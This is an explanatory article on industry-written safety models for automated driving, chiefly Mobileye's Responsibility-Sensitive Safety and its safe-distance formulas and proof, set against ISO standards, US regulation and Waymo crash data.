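# Company-written safety models for automated driving: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and "Safety First for Automated Driving"

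## Automated driving, its kinds of safety and its kinds of safety document

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, at least under stated conditions. Between 2017 and 2019, several companies developing such systems published their own accounts of what makes one safe. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology owned by Intel, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. In 2019 eleven car makers, suppliers and technology companies published a white paper, "Safety First for Automated Driving" (SaFAD). Standards committees later took up ideas from both. Such texts may have advanced safety practice, or they may have taken the place of stricter rules that outsiders would have set. The question matters beyond cars because developers of frontier AI models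 now also write their own safety frameworks.

### What the system does, and where

The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, in which SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person either drives or supervises features that steer and brake. The term automated driving system (ADS) applies from Level 3 upward, where the system performs the complete driving task (SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, 2021). According to the J3016 wording quoted by ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, the term applies whether or not the system works only in limited conditions.

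Levels 3 and 4 matter most here, and they differ in what happens when the system reaches its limits. Under the definitions in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a human must respond when a Level 3 system requests help, while a Level 4 system must handle the situation even if nobody responds. A safety argument for a Level 3 car therefore depends partly on a person who may have been reading email just before the request. A Level 4 car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a safe place. The levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, so one car can offer Level 3 in a motorway jam and Level 2 everywhere else. In the United States, the manufacturer decides the level of its own system.

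The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of conditions its developers design it for. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) includes geography, time of day, the environment and road features among the limits of an ODD. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives freeway traffic jams and a single neighborhood in good weather as two examples. Any claim that a system is safe applies only within its ODD. The developer sets the ODD, and a narrow one makes the claim easier to support.

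Engineers divide the work of an automated driving system into stages. The *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety, lists four: sensing the surroundings, perceiving what the sensor data mean, planning a response, and controlling the steering, power and brakes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced RSS, combines the first two, leaving sensing, planning and acting. It also calls planning "driving policy", which covers strategic decisions, such as changing lanes, and tactical ones, such as overtaking a particular car.

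Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues single out driving policy because it is so hard to test. Engineers can test sensing by running recorded data through the software and comparing its output with what was really there, since that output has little effect on the scene. The car's own movements do change what its cameras see, but they think engineers can handle this by augmenting the data. Engineers can't test a planner this way, because other drivers react to what the car does. If the car edges forward, the next driver may or may not brake, and old footage shows only how that driver responded to something else.

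### Functional safety, SOTIF and nominal safety

An automated car can crash because a part failed, because its parts worked but were not good enough, or because it made a bad decision on good information. Engineers have a separate name for safety against each of these causes.

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in hardware or software. The standard for it is ISO 26262, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2018) covers hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. In a hypothetical case, a memory error erases a braking command for half a second and the car hits the one ahead. Engineers list such hazards and rate each by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and how well a human driver could control the car after the failure. The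 ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. The third rating reflects the standard's age because it assumes a human driver. A Level 4 car may have nobody to take control, so that rating no longer distinguishes one hazard from another.

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) concerns a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), the first published version of ISO 21448, gives two examples: a function that cannot correctly comprehend a situation, and one that handles variations in sensor input or the environment poorly. For example, software might fail to detect a pedestrian in the glare of a low winter sun, even though the camera meets its specification and no component has failed. SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while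 a Level 2 feature is on.

"Nominal safety" is Mobileye's term for whether a car makes safe decisions when all its hardware and software run without error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car with perfect functional safety could still crash into everything around it because of bad logic.

A collision on 14 February 2016 fits this description. A Lexus SUV that Google was testing in Mountain View, California, struck the side of a public bus while trying to get around some sandbags. CBS News reported from Google's accident filing that the car was moving at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, and that nobody was hurt. The car had detected the bus but, according to Google's account in the AI Incident Database, had "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of it." The test driver, who had been watching the bus in a mirror, expected the same thing and did not step in. Google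 accepted some responsibility and added that human drivers misread each other in this way every day.

It seems fairest to treat nominal safety as the planning part of SOTIF under a different name. The bus collision could go under either heading, since a wrong prediction about a bus is also a failure to comprehend the situation. The 2019 text of ISO 21448 already had a clause on verifying decision algorithms, and the contents list of the full standard from ISO (2022) includes a sense-plan-act model much like Mobileye's. Mobileye still had a point, because ISO 21448 offers guidance on how to design, verify and validate a system. An engineer who follows it will look for dangerous decisions, but still needs a definition of one that specifies, for example, how small a gap is too small or when a car may count on a bus to give way. RSS was an attempt to supply such definitions.

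### From company paper to regulation

The texts in this field look alike, with numbered principles, definitions and diagrams, but they differ greatly in who had to agree to them.

| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | Must anyone comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company paper | One company's staff | The company | No |
| Consortium white paper | Staff of several companies | Those companies | No |
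| ISO technical report (TR) | Experts on an ISO committee | A simple majority of the participating national bodies that vote | No; it contains no requirements |
| ISO technical specification (TS) | Experts on an ISO committee | Two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote | Not by itself; it does contain requirements |
| Full ISO standard | Experts on an ISO committee | Two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Not by itself; a law or contract can demand it |
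| Regulation | A government body | That body, in the US after public comment | Yes |

Companies have no vote at ISO, where the voting members are national standards bodies. These bodies nominate experts, including company engineers, to draft the standards, so a firm that wants to shape an ISO text does so mostly through the draft. Under the ISO/IEC procedural rules, a national body's vote against a final draft standard counts only if it gives technical reasons. A national body that has signed up to take part in a committee's work, called a participating member, can also appeal on the ground that a committee's action harms public safety.

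An ISO technical report must be "entirely informative" and must not even imply that it sets requirements. ISO says such reports are used to convey survey data, experimental results or the state of the art. A technical specification, by contrast, is "normative", meaning that it contains provisions a company can claim to meet and an assessor can find unmet. Committees choose a specification when a subject is still developing, or when they lack the agreement needed for a full standard, and they must review it within three years. ISO also has a quicker normative form, the publicly available specification (PAS), which needs only a simple majority and lasts at most six years. ISO 21448 began as a PAS.

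ISO standards, though normative, are voluntary until a legislator, a customer or a court makes them binding. The British edition of the 2019 SOTIF document carries a warning that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations." Other bodies also publish standards in this field, including the American organization Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL 4600 covers safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe).

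Regulation is binding, but in the United States it too relies heavily on the companies. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. D'Agostino and colleagues call these standards largely self-administered. They call the agency's recall power limited and reactive, since the agency uses it after evidence of unreasonable risk has emerged.

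### The gap of 2017 to 2019

When Mobileye published RSS in 2017, no document on the upper levels of that ladder contained a rule for driving decisions. ISO 26262 deliberately excluded the subject. According to a summary by BSI, the British standards body, the edition then in force did not address the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. ISO (2018) kept the exclusion in the revised standard.

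A company building a Level 4 car in 2018 had a mature standard for its electronics but no published standard for judging whether the car drove well. ISO 21448 was the natural place to fill that gap, but it developed slowly. The January 2019 version was a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) intended for emergency braking and Level 1 and 2 driver assistance. Developers could consider it for higher levels, but ISO cautioned that they might need additional measures. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) extended the scope to Level 5 when it was published as a full standard in June 2022, and ISO has already marked it for revision.

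American federal policy rested on NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems*, guidance published in September 2017 that listed twelve safety elements for developers to consider, including the ODD, validation methods, cybersecurity, data recording and what the car does when something goes wrong. NHTSA described the guidance as "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism", and said there was no single standard for measuring how a company had addressed any of the elements. It encouraged companies to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment explaining their approach, and knew of 26 such assessments by 28 December 2020. In July of that year, 66 companies had permits to test on public roads in California alone, so most of them had apparently not published one.

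NHTSA kept its power to investigate defects and order remedies, which applies to an ADS as it does to an airbag, and states such as California ran their own permit schemes. But a defect investigation starts from evidence of a risk in a particular vehicle, and a testing permit does not define safe driving.

In a December 2020 notice, NHTSA wrote that a binding performance standard for ADS might be premature. To write one, the agency needs an objective measure of performance and a repeatable test. The wrong measure could constrain the wrong things, miss the dangerous ones, give the public false confidence and slow the technology down. That is a serious argument, though it means much depends on whoever proposes measures in the meantime. NHTSA's own candidate was the Instantaneous Safety Metric of 2017, which projects the paths that a car and those around it could physically take over the next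 moments and works out which combinations would end in a crash. It required so much computation that NHTSA's researchers later developed a version that needed less. The other candidates in the notice came largely from industry. They included RSS, SaFAD and the chip maker Nvidia's Safety Force Field, all listed as efforts "under consideration."

NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* still names the 2017 document as the agency's last guidance on the subject. The agency plans to release a draft replacement, chapter by chapter, for public comment.

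### Three questions for each document

A company text published in such a gap can be a real contribution, a way of keeping others out, or a document that few people use. Three questions help tell these apart.

Citations and endorsements are weak evidence that a document added content that engineers used. Better evidence is a formula that runs in a vehicle, a test that a laboratory performs, or a requirement that a later standard keeps in substance.

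A company can revise its own safety paper whenever it likes, and outside readers can only object. Once a text enters an ISO committee, national bodies can vote on it, but passengers and other road users still cannot. A published rule is also of little use to outsiders who want to check a car's safety unless they have both the numbers the company has put into the rule and data from the car.

The charge of displacement is that a company text took the place of something stricter. This is the hardest charge to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the text. The gap existed before the company papers, so it doesn't prove that they displaced anything. A convincing case would have to identify a stricter standard or rule that somebody was actually preparing, and show that the company text led a committee or regulator to weaken, delay or drop it.

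## Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: the rules and the proof

Mobileye built RSS on the argument that developers need a definition of safe driving and a proof that the car keeps to it. Companies usually try to show that a car is safe by counting the miles its fleet drives without a serious crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called this approach "naive at best" and argued that nobody could drive far enough for it to work.

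### The case against counting miles

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the fatality rate for human driving at 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one death in a million hours. It assumes that society will accept machines only at a rate a thousand times lower, 10⁻⁹ per hour, a figure inspired by air bags and aviation standards. A company would need about a billion hours of driving to demonstrate that rate, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph.

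Their figure for human drivers is a little high. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At 30 mph that is one death in roughly 2.4 to 3 million hours, so the target rate is about 330 to 420 times lower than the human rate, and the argument still holds.

Suppose a fatal crash has probability p in any hour, and a company watches its cars for 1/p hours. The chance that it sees no fatal crash is (1 − p)^(1/p), which is about 37% for small p. The paper's lemma proves a looser bound, at least e⁻² or 13.5%, which is enough for its purpose. A car with a fatal crash probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target of 10⁻⁹, therefore has a better than one in three chance of driving 100 million hours, or three billion miles, without a fatal crash, which is the same record a perfect car would have.

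Software updates add to the test driving required. Because other drivers react to the car, changing even one line of the planner's code changes the situations the car meets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that each change creates a new system, so the test miles must be driven again. They also reject simulation as a solution, because a simulator would have to reproduce human drivers, including their reckless behavior, and they think validating such a simulator would be harder than building a safe car.

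### What driverless fleets have shown since

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to deaths, which are rare. Injuries are far more common, so a fleet can measure them over far fewer miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than a benchmark for human drivers in the same five areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. That is about 180 injury crashes instead of the roughly 1,020 expected at the human rate, and 3 serious ones instead of 58.

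These comparisons are the company's own, and their results depend on the benchmark. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, but it makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. An insurance study partly answers that objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars produced 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the driving population as a whole and 90% fewer than the latest cars with modern driver assistance.

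In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of the American car insurers, published an independent study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These made up 22% of 736 reports, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. On that basis Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute could not make the same comparison for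 other companies because they do not have to disclose their driverless mileage.

Waymo pools deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company has not yet driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to have roughly three or four fatal crashes in 271 million miles, though the national rate includes freeways and Waymo's comparison leaves them out. Even a record with no deaths would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the human rate. Mobileye's target is much further off. Waymo's fleet has driven less than 1% of 30 billion miles, and at its latest quarterly pace of 50 million, the whole distance would take about 150 years.

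Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were therefore right about the target they chose, but wrong to dismiss mileage in general. Their point about software updates has also weakened. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison in which Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. After years of software changes, the figure is 82% over 271.3 million miles. A fault in the newest release could still be obscured by such a total, but the record does not look like that of a system that starts over with every update.

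A company can measure its driverless cars' injury rate only after putting them on public roads, so mileage data cannot help it decide beforehand whether they are ready. Waymo calls its own figures retrospective and says it judges readiness through its safety case. RSS was meant for the decision made before deployment.

### Five rules

No driver can rule out every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on all sides, can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the garage. They therefore set a lower bar, which is that the car should never be the one responsible for a crash. The October 2018 version of their paper builds this up from five rules:

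1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not recklessly move in front of another car.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Drive cautiously where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Any driving instructor would agree with these rules, but RSS has to replace words such as "recklessly" with numbers. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains from a logician's perspective how this is done. For each kind of traffic situation, RSS pairs a condition with a response. The condition depends only on present positions and speeds, so a computer can check it immediately. The response is a way of driving, usually some form of braking, that avoids a collision provided the car begins it while the condition still holds.

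A separate planner decides where the car goes, and RSS limits the commands that the planner may issue. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw this as an advantage for machine learning, because a company could use a learned planner that nobody fully understands and check each of its commands against human-readable rules.

### The safe following distance

The simplest rule concerns one car following another in a lane. It sets the smallest safe gap by considering the worst case its assumptions allow. The front car brakes as hard as it ever will. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can for its full response time, then brakes only as hard as the rule requires.

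Write v for the speed of the rear car, u for the speed of the front car, ρ for the response time, a for the rear car's greatest acceleration, b for the braking it guarantees, and B for the hardest braking it expects from the front car. During the response time the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. Braking from that speed at rate b takes a further (v + aρ)²/2b. Meanwhile the front car, braking at B, travels u²/2B before it stops, and the rear car can use that distance too. The gap has to cover the difference:

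**safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B**

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula deliberately assumes gentle braking by the rear car, at what Hasuo describes as the hardest rate that is still comfortable, and emergency braking by the car ahead.

The formula compares only the two cars' final positions, so the proof must also show that they do not touch before then. Hasuo shows this by considering each way the two speeds can change over time. In every case the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so only those moments need checking. This depends on B being larger than b, and the formula can fail otherwise.

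### A worked example, and who picks the numbers

In this example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h or 67 mph). The cautious settings below give the rear car a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², and assume the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The brisk settings shorten the response time to half a second and raise the rear car's guaranteed braking to 6 m/s². The last column keeps the cautious settings but puts no limit on how hard the front car can brake.

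| Distance in metres | Cautious settings | Brisk settings | Cautious, no limit on front car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear car, during response time | 31 | 15.25 | 31 |
| Rear car, while braking | 128 | 80.1 | 128 |
| Front car, while braking | −56.25 | −56.25 | 0 |
| **Safe distance** | **102.75** | **39.1** | **159** |

The cars' stopping points confirm the cautious result. The rear car covers 31 m in the first second and reaches 32 m/s. It then takes 8 seconds and another 128 m to stop, so it comes to rest 159 m from where it began. The front car stops after 3.75 seconds and 56.25 m. It started 102.75 m ahead, so it also comes to rest at the 159 m mark, and the bumpers just touch.

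The proof is equally valid for all three columns, but the cars would drive very differently. A gap of 103 m is about 3.4 seconds of travel at this speed, and 39 m is 1.3 seconds. Elsewhere in the paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a gap of 45 m at 30 m/s and observe that ordinary motorway drivers often keep much less. With the cautious settings, their formula requires more than twice that 45 m. Other drivers would probably keep moving into the space, and the car would keep dropping back. Hasuo quotes sample values with a response time of 0.3 seconds and the other cautious settings unchanged, which give a gap of about 70 m.

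This makes it hard to accept the paper's assurance that RSS does not lead to very defensive driving. The paper suggests that readers can put in reasonable values and see that normal manoeuvres come nowhere near breaking the rules, which is more or less believable with the brisk settings. It offers little evidence from driving, citing a merging scenario in an earlier paper by the same authors.

The last column shows why the rules have to assume something about other drivers. With no limit on its braking, the front car could stop instantly, and the car behind would need a gap of 159 m. Any smaller gap relies on the front car not doing that. But a company can easily adjust the assumption. If it lowers the assumed maximum braking of the front car from 8 m/s² to 6 m/s², the cautious gap falls from 103 m to 84 m without any change to the company's own car, and the proof still holds.

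Presumably no company would want to choose cautious numbers on its own, since its cars would be slower and more annoying than a competitor's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that regulators should set both the response time and the maximum braking, and they called for an early discussion of these values. Their employer, Mobileye, is franker about the politics in its RSS fact sheet, which says the variables can be tuned for particular countries so that societies and regulators will accept the result. A theorem cannot settle how much slower traffic a country should tolerate for fewer crashes, and in practice the question went first to a standards committee.

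### Danger and the proper response

The same reasoning applies to other directions. When two cars approach head-on, the other car's movement no longer reduces the gap needed, so the safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances. On the cautious settings, with both cars at 30 m/s, that distance is 318 m.

The rule for sideways distance is similar. Each car may accelerate sideways up to some limit during the response time, and must then brake sideways until it is moving straight along its lane. The distance is safe if a small margin remains between the cars at the end. Suppose, for illustration, that the response time is 1 second, the limit on sideways acceleration is 0.2 m/s² and the sideways braking is 0.8 m/s². Two cars driving straight, side by side, then need about 25 cm between them plus the margin. If one is already drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need about a metre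 plus the margin.

A situation counts as dangerous only when the distances between two cars are unsafe both lengthwise and sideways. A safe sideways distance is therefore enough for cars side by side in neighbouring lanes, and a safe lengthwise distance is enough for cars following one another in the same lane. The October 2018 text uses the term "danger threshold time" for the moment when both distances become unsafe.

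Each car's proper response, meaning what it must do next, depends on which gap protected it just before that moment. If one car closes up on another in the same lane, the lengthwise gap was the protection, so the rear car must brake at its guaranteed rate or harder once the response time is over. The front car can drive normally but must not brake harder than the assumed maximum, because the driver behind is relying on that limit. If a car in the next lane starts to move across just ahead of its neighbour, the sideways gap was the protection, so both cars must stop moving sideways. A car keeping its lane already meets this requirement, so only the car cutting in has to change what it is doing.

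RSS would have changed how Google's test car behaved in February 2016, when it edged into the side of a bus. On the cautious settings, a bus at 15 mph must be about 17 m behind a car moving at 2 mph, and the gap was smaller than that. RSS would therefore have required the car to stop moving sideways, whatever it predicted the bus driver would do.

The fifth rule adds a duty to make up for other people's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a car follows another at a proper distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment, revealing a third car stopped in the lane. The follower did nothing wrong but may not have room to stop. It must swerve if it can do so without hitting anyone. If a car alongside prevents that, the follower brakes, and under RSS it is not responsible if it crashes.

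### Junctions, hidden roads and pedestrians

At a junction there is no shared lane, so "in front" and "behind" don't have their ordinary meaning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assign each car a route, and give one route priority where the traffic rules do. Two cars on crossing routes are safe if the car without priority could still stop before entering the other's path, even after accelerating throughout its response time. They are also safe if one is nearer the crossing and the other could stay behind it by braking, or if they could never reach the same spot at the same time.

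The rule that right of way is "given, not taken" means that a car with priority must still avoid hitting another if it can. In the paper's example, a car is stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red, while another approaches on green. The approaching car must stop if it has room.

The rules also require assumptions about traffic the car cannot see. When a car leaves a parking lot onto a narrow street, a building may block its view. If it had to allow for vehicles coming at any speed, it could never pull out. The paper lets it assume a top speed, and one version suggests 60 km/h on a street with a limit of 30. The car then creeps forward slowly enough to be safe if a vehicle is approaching at that speed just out of sight. The ordinary rules apply from the moment the other vehicle comes into view, which the paper calls the exposure time.

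The same method applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. Someone standing beside a residential street who reacts in half a second and can speed up or slow down at 2 m/s² could move half a metre before stopping, so the car must be able to stay that far away. With the same values, an earlier version of the paper gives about 15 m for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h. This looks like a mistake, because the paper's own method gives about 5 m.

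The difficult case is a child running out from between parked cars. The earlier version calculates that a car prepared for this would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even at 5 m from the parked cars, and rejects that as too defensive. Instead, it excuses the car if it braked properly once the child appeared and if its average speed from then until the impact was lower than the child's. At 2 m from the parked cars, with the brisk settings above, this still limits the car to about 10 km/h. The looser October 2018 version lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step out into its path, as most human drivers do on most streets. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a collision with a child who does run out, which is the accident many people would most want it to prevent.

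### Why nobody collides if everyone complies

The central theorem is that no collisions occur if all road users follow the proper response. The proof uses induction, which means showing that a claim is true at the start and that, if it has been true so far, it stays true at the next step.

The proof starts with two cars that are stationary or not in danger, and assumes that they have not collided up to now. If the situation is not dangerous at the next instant, at least one of the two distances is safe, so the cars are not touching. If it is dangerous, one distance was still safe at the danger threshold. A safe distance is defined as one at which the proper response keeps the cars apart even in the worst case the assumptions permit. Both cars have made the proper response since the threshold, so they have not collided. The same reasoning applies to every later instant.

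Under RSS, the car only has to check that its next move leaves it able to respond properly, so it does not have to predict far ahead. This helps because an action now might in principle lead to a crash ten minutes later through a long chain of other people's reactions, and no computer could search all those futures.

The check also requires little computation even in heavy traffic, because the car examines its situation with each other road user separately, without considering how the others might combine. For ten nearby vehicles, RSS needs ten checks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate how many states are possible when a program considers the vehicles together. If it describes each vehicle by six quantities and allows ten values for each, one vehicle has a million possible states and ten vehicles have 10⁶⁰.

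RSS's separate checks don't require conflicting responses, because RSS defines the response relative to the road. The car must brake along the lane and stop moving across it. It can always do both together, so it can satisfy every constraint, however many there are. If the rule were instead to move away from whichever car is too close, a car with a neighbour on each side would have to move both ways at once. Anyone who hits the braking car from behind has failed to keep a safe distance.

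Hidden vehicles complicate the theorem, because a car cannot respond to something it does not see. The October 2018 text handles this with a second induction, on the distance between road users. Two road users 10 cm apart must be able to see each other, so they respond properly. If all pairs up to some distance respond properly but a pair slightly further apart does not, something must be blocking the view between them. If it is a third vehicle, it is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so it is already responding properly to both. Neither of the hidden pair can then rule out the other's presence, and each should have been driving as if the other were there, which contradicts the assumption that they do not respond properly. The printed proof considers only a road user as the obstacle. Where a wall blocks the view, the argument has to rely on the assumed speed limits for hidden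 traffic instead.

The rules and the proof concern planning, and the proof assumes that the car knows where everything is. The paper returns to statistics for sensing errors. It proposes combining sensing systems so that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support the 10⁻⁹ target.

### From blame to duty of care

The paper changed between 2017 and late 2018 in ways that affect what the theorem means. The first version assigned blame for a crash to whoever had put the cars in a position where it was unavoidable. If one car had been following another, the rear car was to blame. If one had cut in, both were to blame, unless one of them was close to the centre of its lane and was not moving sideways faster than the other. That version also assumed that all cars brake equally hard, which gives a much shorter following distance than the cautious settings do.

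Intel's publicity for RSS claimed more than the mathematics supports. On 17 October 2017 Intel announced a "formula to prove safety" at a forum in Seoul, where Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, presented it. According to the announcement, the formula could bring certainty to questions of liability, and a car in its "Safe State" could not cause an accident, whatever other vehicles did. The paper supports the claim about causing accidents only under RSS's own definition of responsibility. If the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, a car that follows every rule can still run into it. RSS would not hold the following car responsible, but that would not make the people in either car safer.

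In Seoul, Shashua called on the industry and policymakers to write standards for deciding who is at fault when human-driven and self-driving cars collide. He also acknowledged needing help with regulators, explaining in CTech's *Intel's Lobbying Power Essential for Driverless Car Push, Says Mobileye CEO* that Mobileye could talk to the Israeli regulator, while Intel could talk to the American one. Later, as Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* reports, he said he could not see any autonomous cars going into production without a standardised safety model, but by 2021 Waymo was running cars without drivers and no such model was in force.

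The fifth version of the paper, in March 2018, had four rules. It presented responsibility as common sense about who causes an accident, and denied that this meant legal blame. The sixth version, in October 2018, added a fifth rule, about avoiding crashes that other people cause. It also went further on the law, describing RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts normally decide what that duty requires, but Mobileye was proposing its own answer, in the form of equations, for a product it hoped to sell. The proposal is open to legal objections as well as technical ones.

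The rules on pedestrians also became more lenient toward the car. In 2017 the car was to blame for hitting a pedestrian unless it was standing still, the pedestrian ran into its side, or the pedestrian was moving impossibly fast. By 2018 blame depended on who had priority. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, and until then it may drive at normal speed. The 2018 rule is closer to how most people would judge such a case, and it also makes the guarantee easier to meet.

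In the 2017 version, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that since every accident has at least one car to blame, a world of blameless cars would have no accidents. In the October 2018 version, they admit that this is not true when drivers cannot see everything. In their example of the car that swerves to reveal a stationary one, the driver behind has obeyed the rules and may still crash. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether anyone can be blamed.

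## What the proof guarantees on real roads

The theorem behind RSS is conditional: if certain things hold, no collision happens. How much it protects anyone depends on how often they hold. For one car following another in a lane, there are four conditions:

- The front car never brakes harder than the assumed maximum.
- The rear car starts braking within its response time and achieves at least its guaranteed rate.
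- The rear car knows the gap and both speeds.
- Somebody has written and proved a rule that fits the situation.

The larger claim, that nobody collides, also requires every other driver, cyclist and pedestrian to respond properly. Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, because human drivers will keep breaking the rules.

### How hard the car in front can brake

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the physical assumptions behind RSS in detail. Intel funded the study and employed Weast, while Koopman and Osyk worked at Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company. The paper describes the study as part of a joint project to validate RSS externally and improve it. The study was only weakly independent, but all three published a gap in the mathematics and a long list of conditions under which the guarantee fails.

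Few vehicles are designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but Koopman and colleagues doubt that every vehicle on public roads stays below that, because owners fit better tyres and brakes. The car in front can also stop faster than any brakes would allow, for instance if it hits a boulder that has just fallen onto the road. Manufacturers could limit how hard every car can brake, but a strict limit would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes.

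With the cautious settings from the earlier worked example, two cars travelling at 30 m/s need a gap of 102.75 m. If the front car violates the model's assumption by braking at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 45 m rather than 56.25 m. A rear car braking at its guaranteed 4 m/s² then needs 11.25 m more than it has, and it hits the stationary car at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). On a dry road, the rear car could probably brake much harder. At 8 m/s² it would stop with more than 50 m to spare. The required gap therefore leaves a margin beyond what the theorem guarantees, but only if the rear car brakes harder than 4 m/s².

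Hasuo compares the excluded events to a comet striking the front car, for which nobody would blame the driver behind.

In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) defend the assumption that other road users comply with the rules. They argue that safety software can enforce the rules in automated vehicles, and that pedestrians need only show common sense under RSS, such as not jumping onto a highway, which law and custom already enforce. The assumption is harder to defend for human drivers. Many follow more closely than RSS permits, so one can still rear-end an automated car that does everything right.

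### Collisions in the middle of braking

The safe-distance formula compares where the two cars come to rest. Koopman and colleagues found that it can miss a collision that happens before they stop. If the rear car has better brakes, its calculated path can pass through the front car and still end behind it.

Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². To keep the arithmetic short, ignore the response time. The rear car stops in 56.25 m and the front car in 50 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 m. Starting from that gap, the equations of motion give the following:

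| Time (s) | Rear speed (m/s) | Front speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 22 | 16 | −1.75 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 10 | −6.25 |
| 3.75 | 0 | 5 | −3.125 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative gap would require the cars to occupy the same space, so they collide after about 0.7 seconds, with the rear car closing at 7 m/s (25 km/h). They actually need a gap of 12.5 m to avoid a collision. The closing speed starts at 10 m/s and falls by 4 m/s every second, so the rear car gains on the front car for 2.5 seconds at an average of 5 m/s.

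Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for this case. The rear car needs enough distance to cover how much the gap shrinks during the response time, plus c²/(2(b − B)), where c is the closing speed at the end of the response time, b is the rear car's braking deceleration and B is the front car's. This distance replaces the original safe distance when it is larger. The correction matters only when the rear car is faster, brakes harder and would match the front car's speed while both are still moving.

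The original theorem still holds, because it excludes this case by requiring B to be larger than b, an assumption that Hasuo calls "crucial". It also doesn't matter if the front car merely happens to brake gently. A gap calculated for braking at 8 m/s² is more than enough when the front car brakes at 4 m/s², since that car is then further ahead at every moment.

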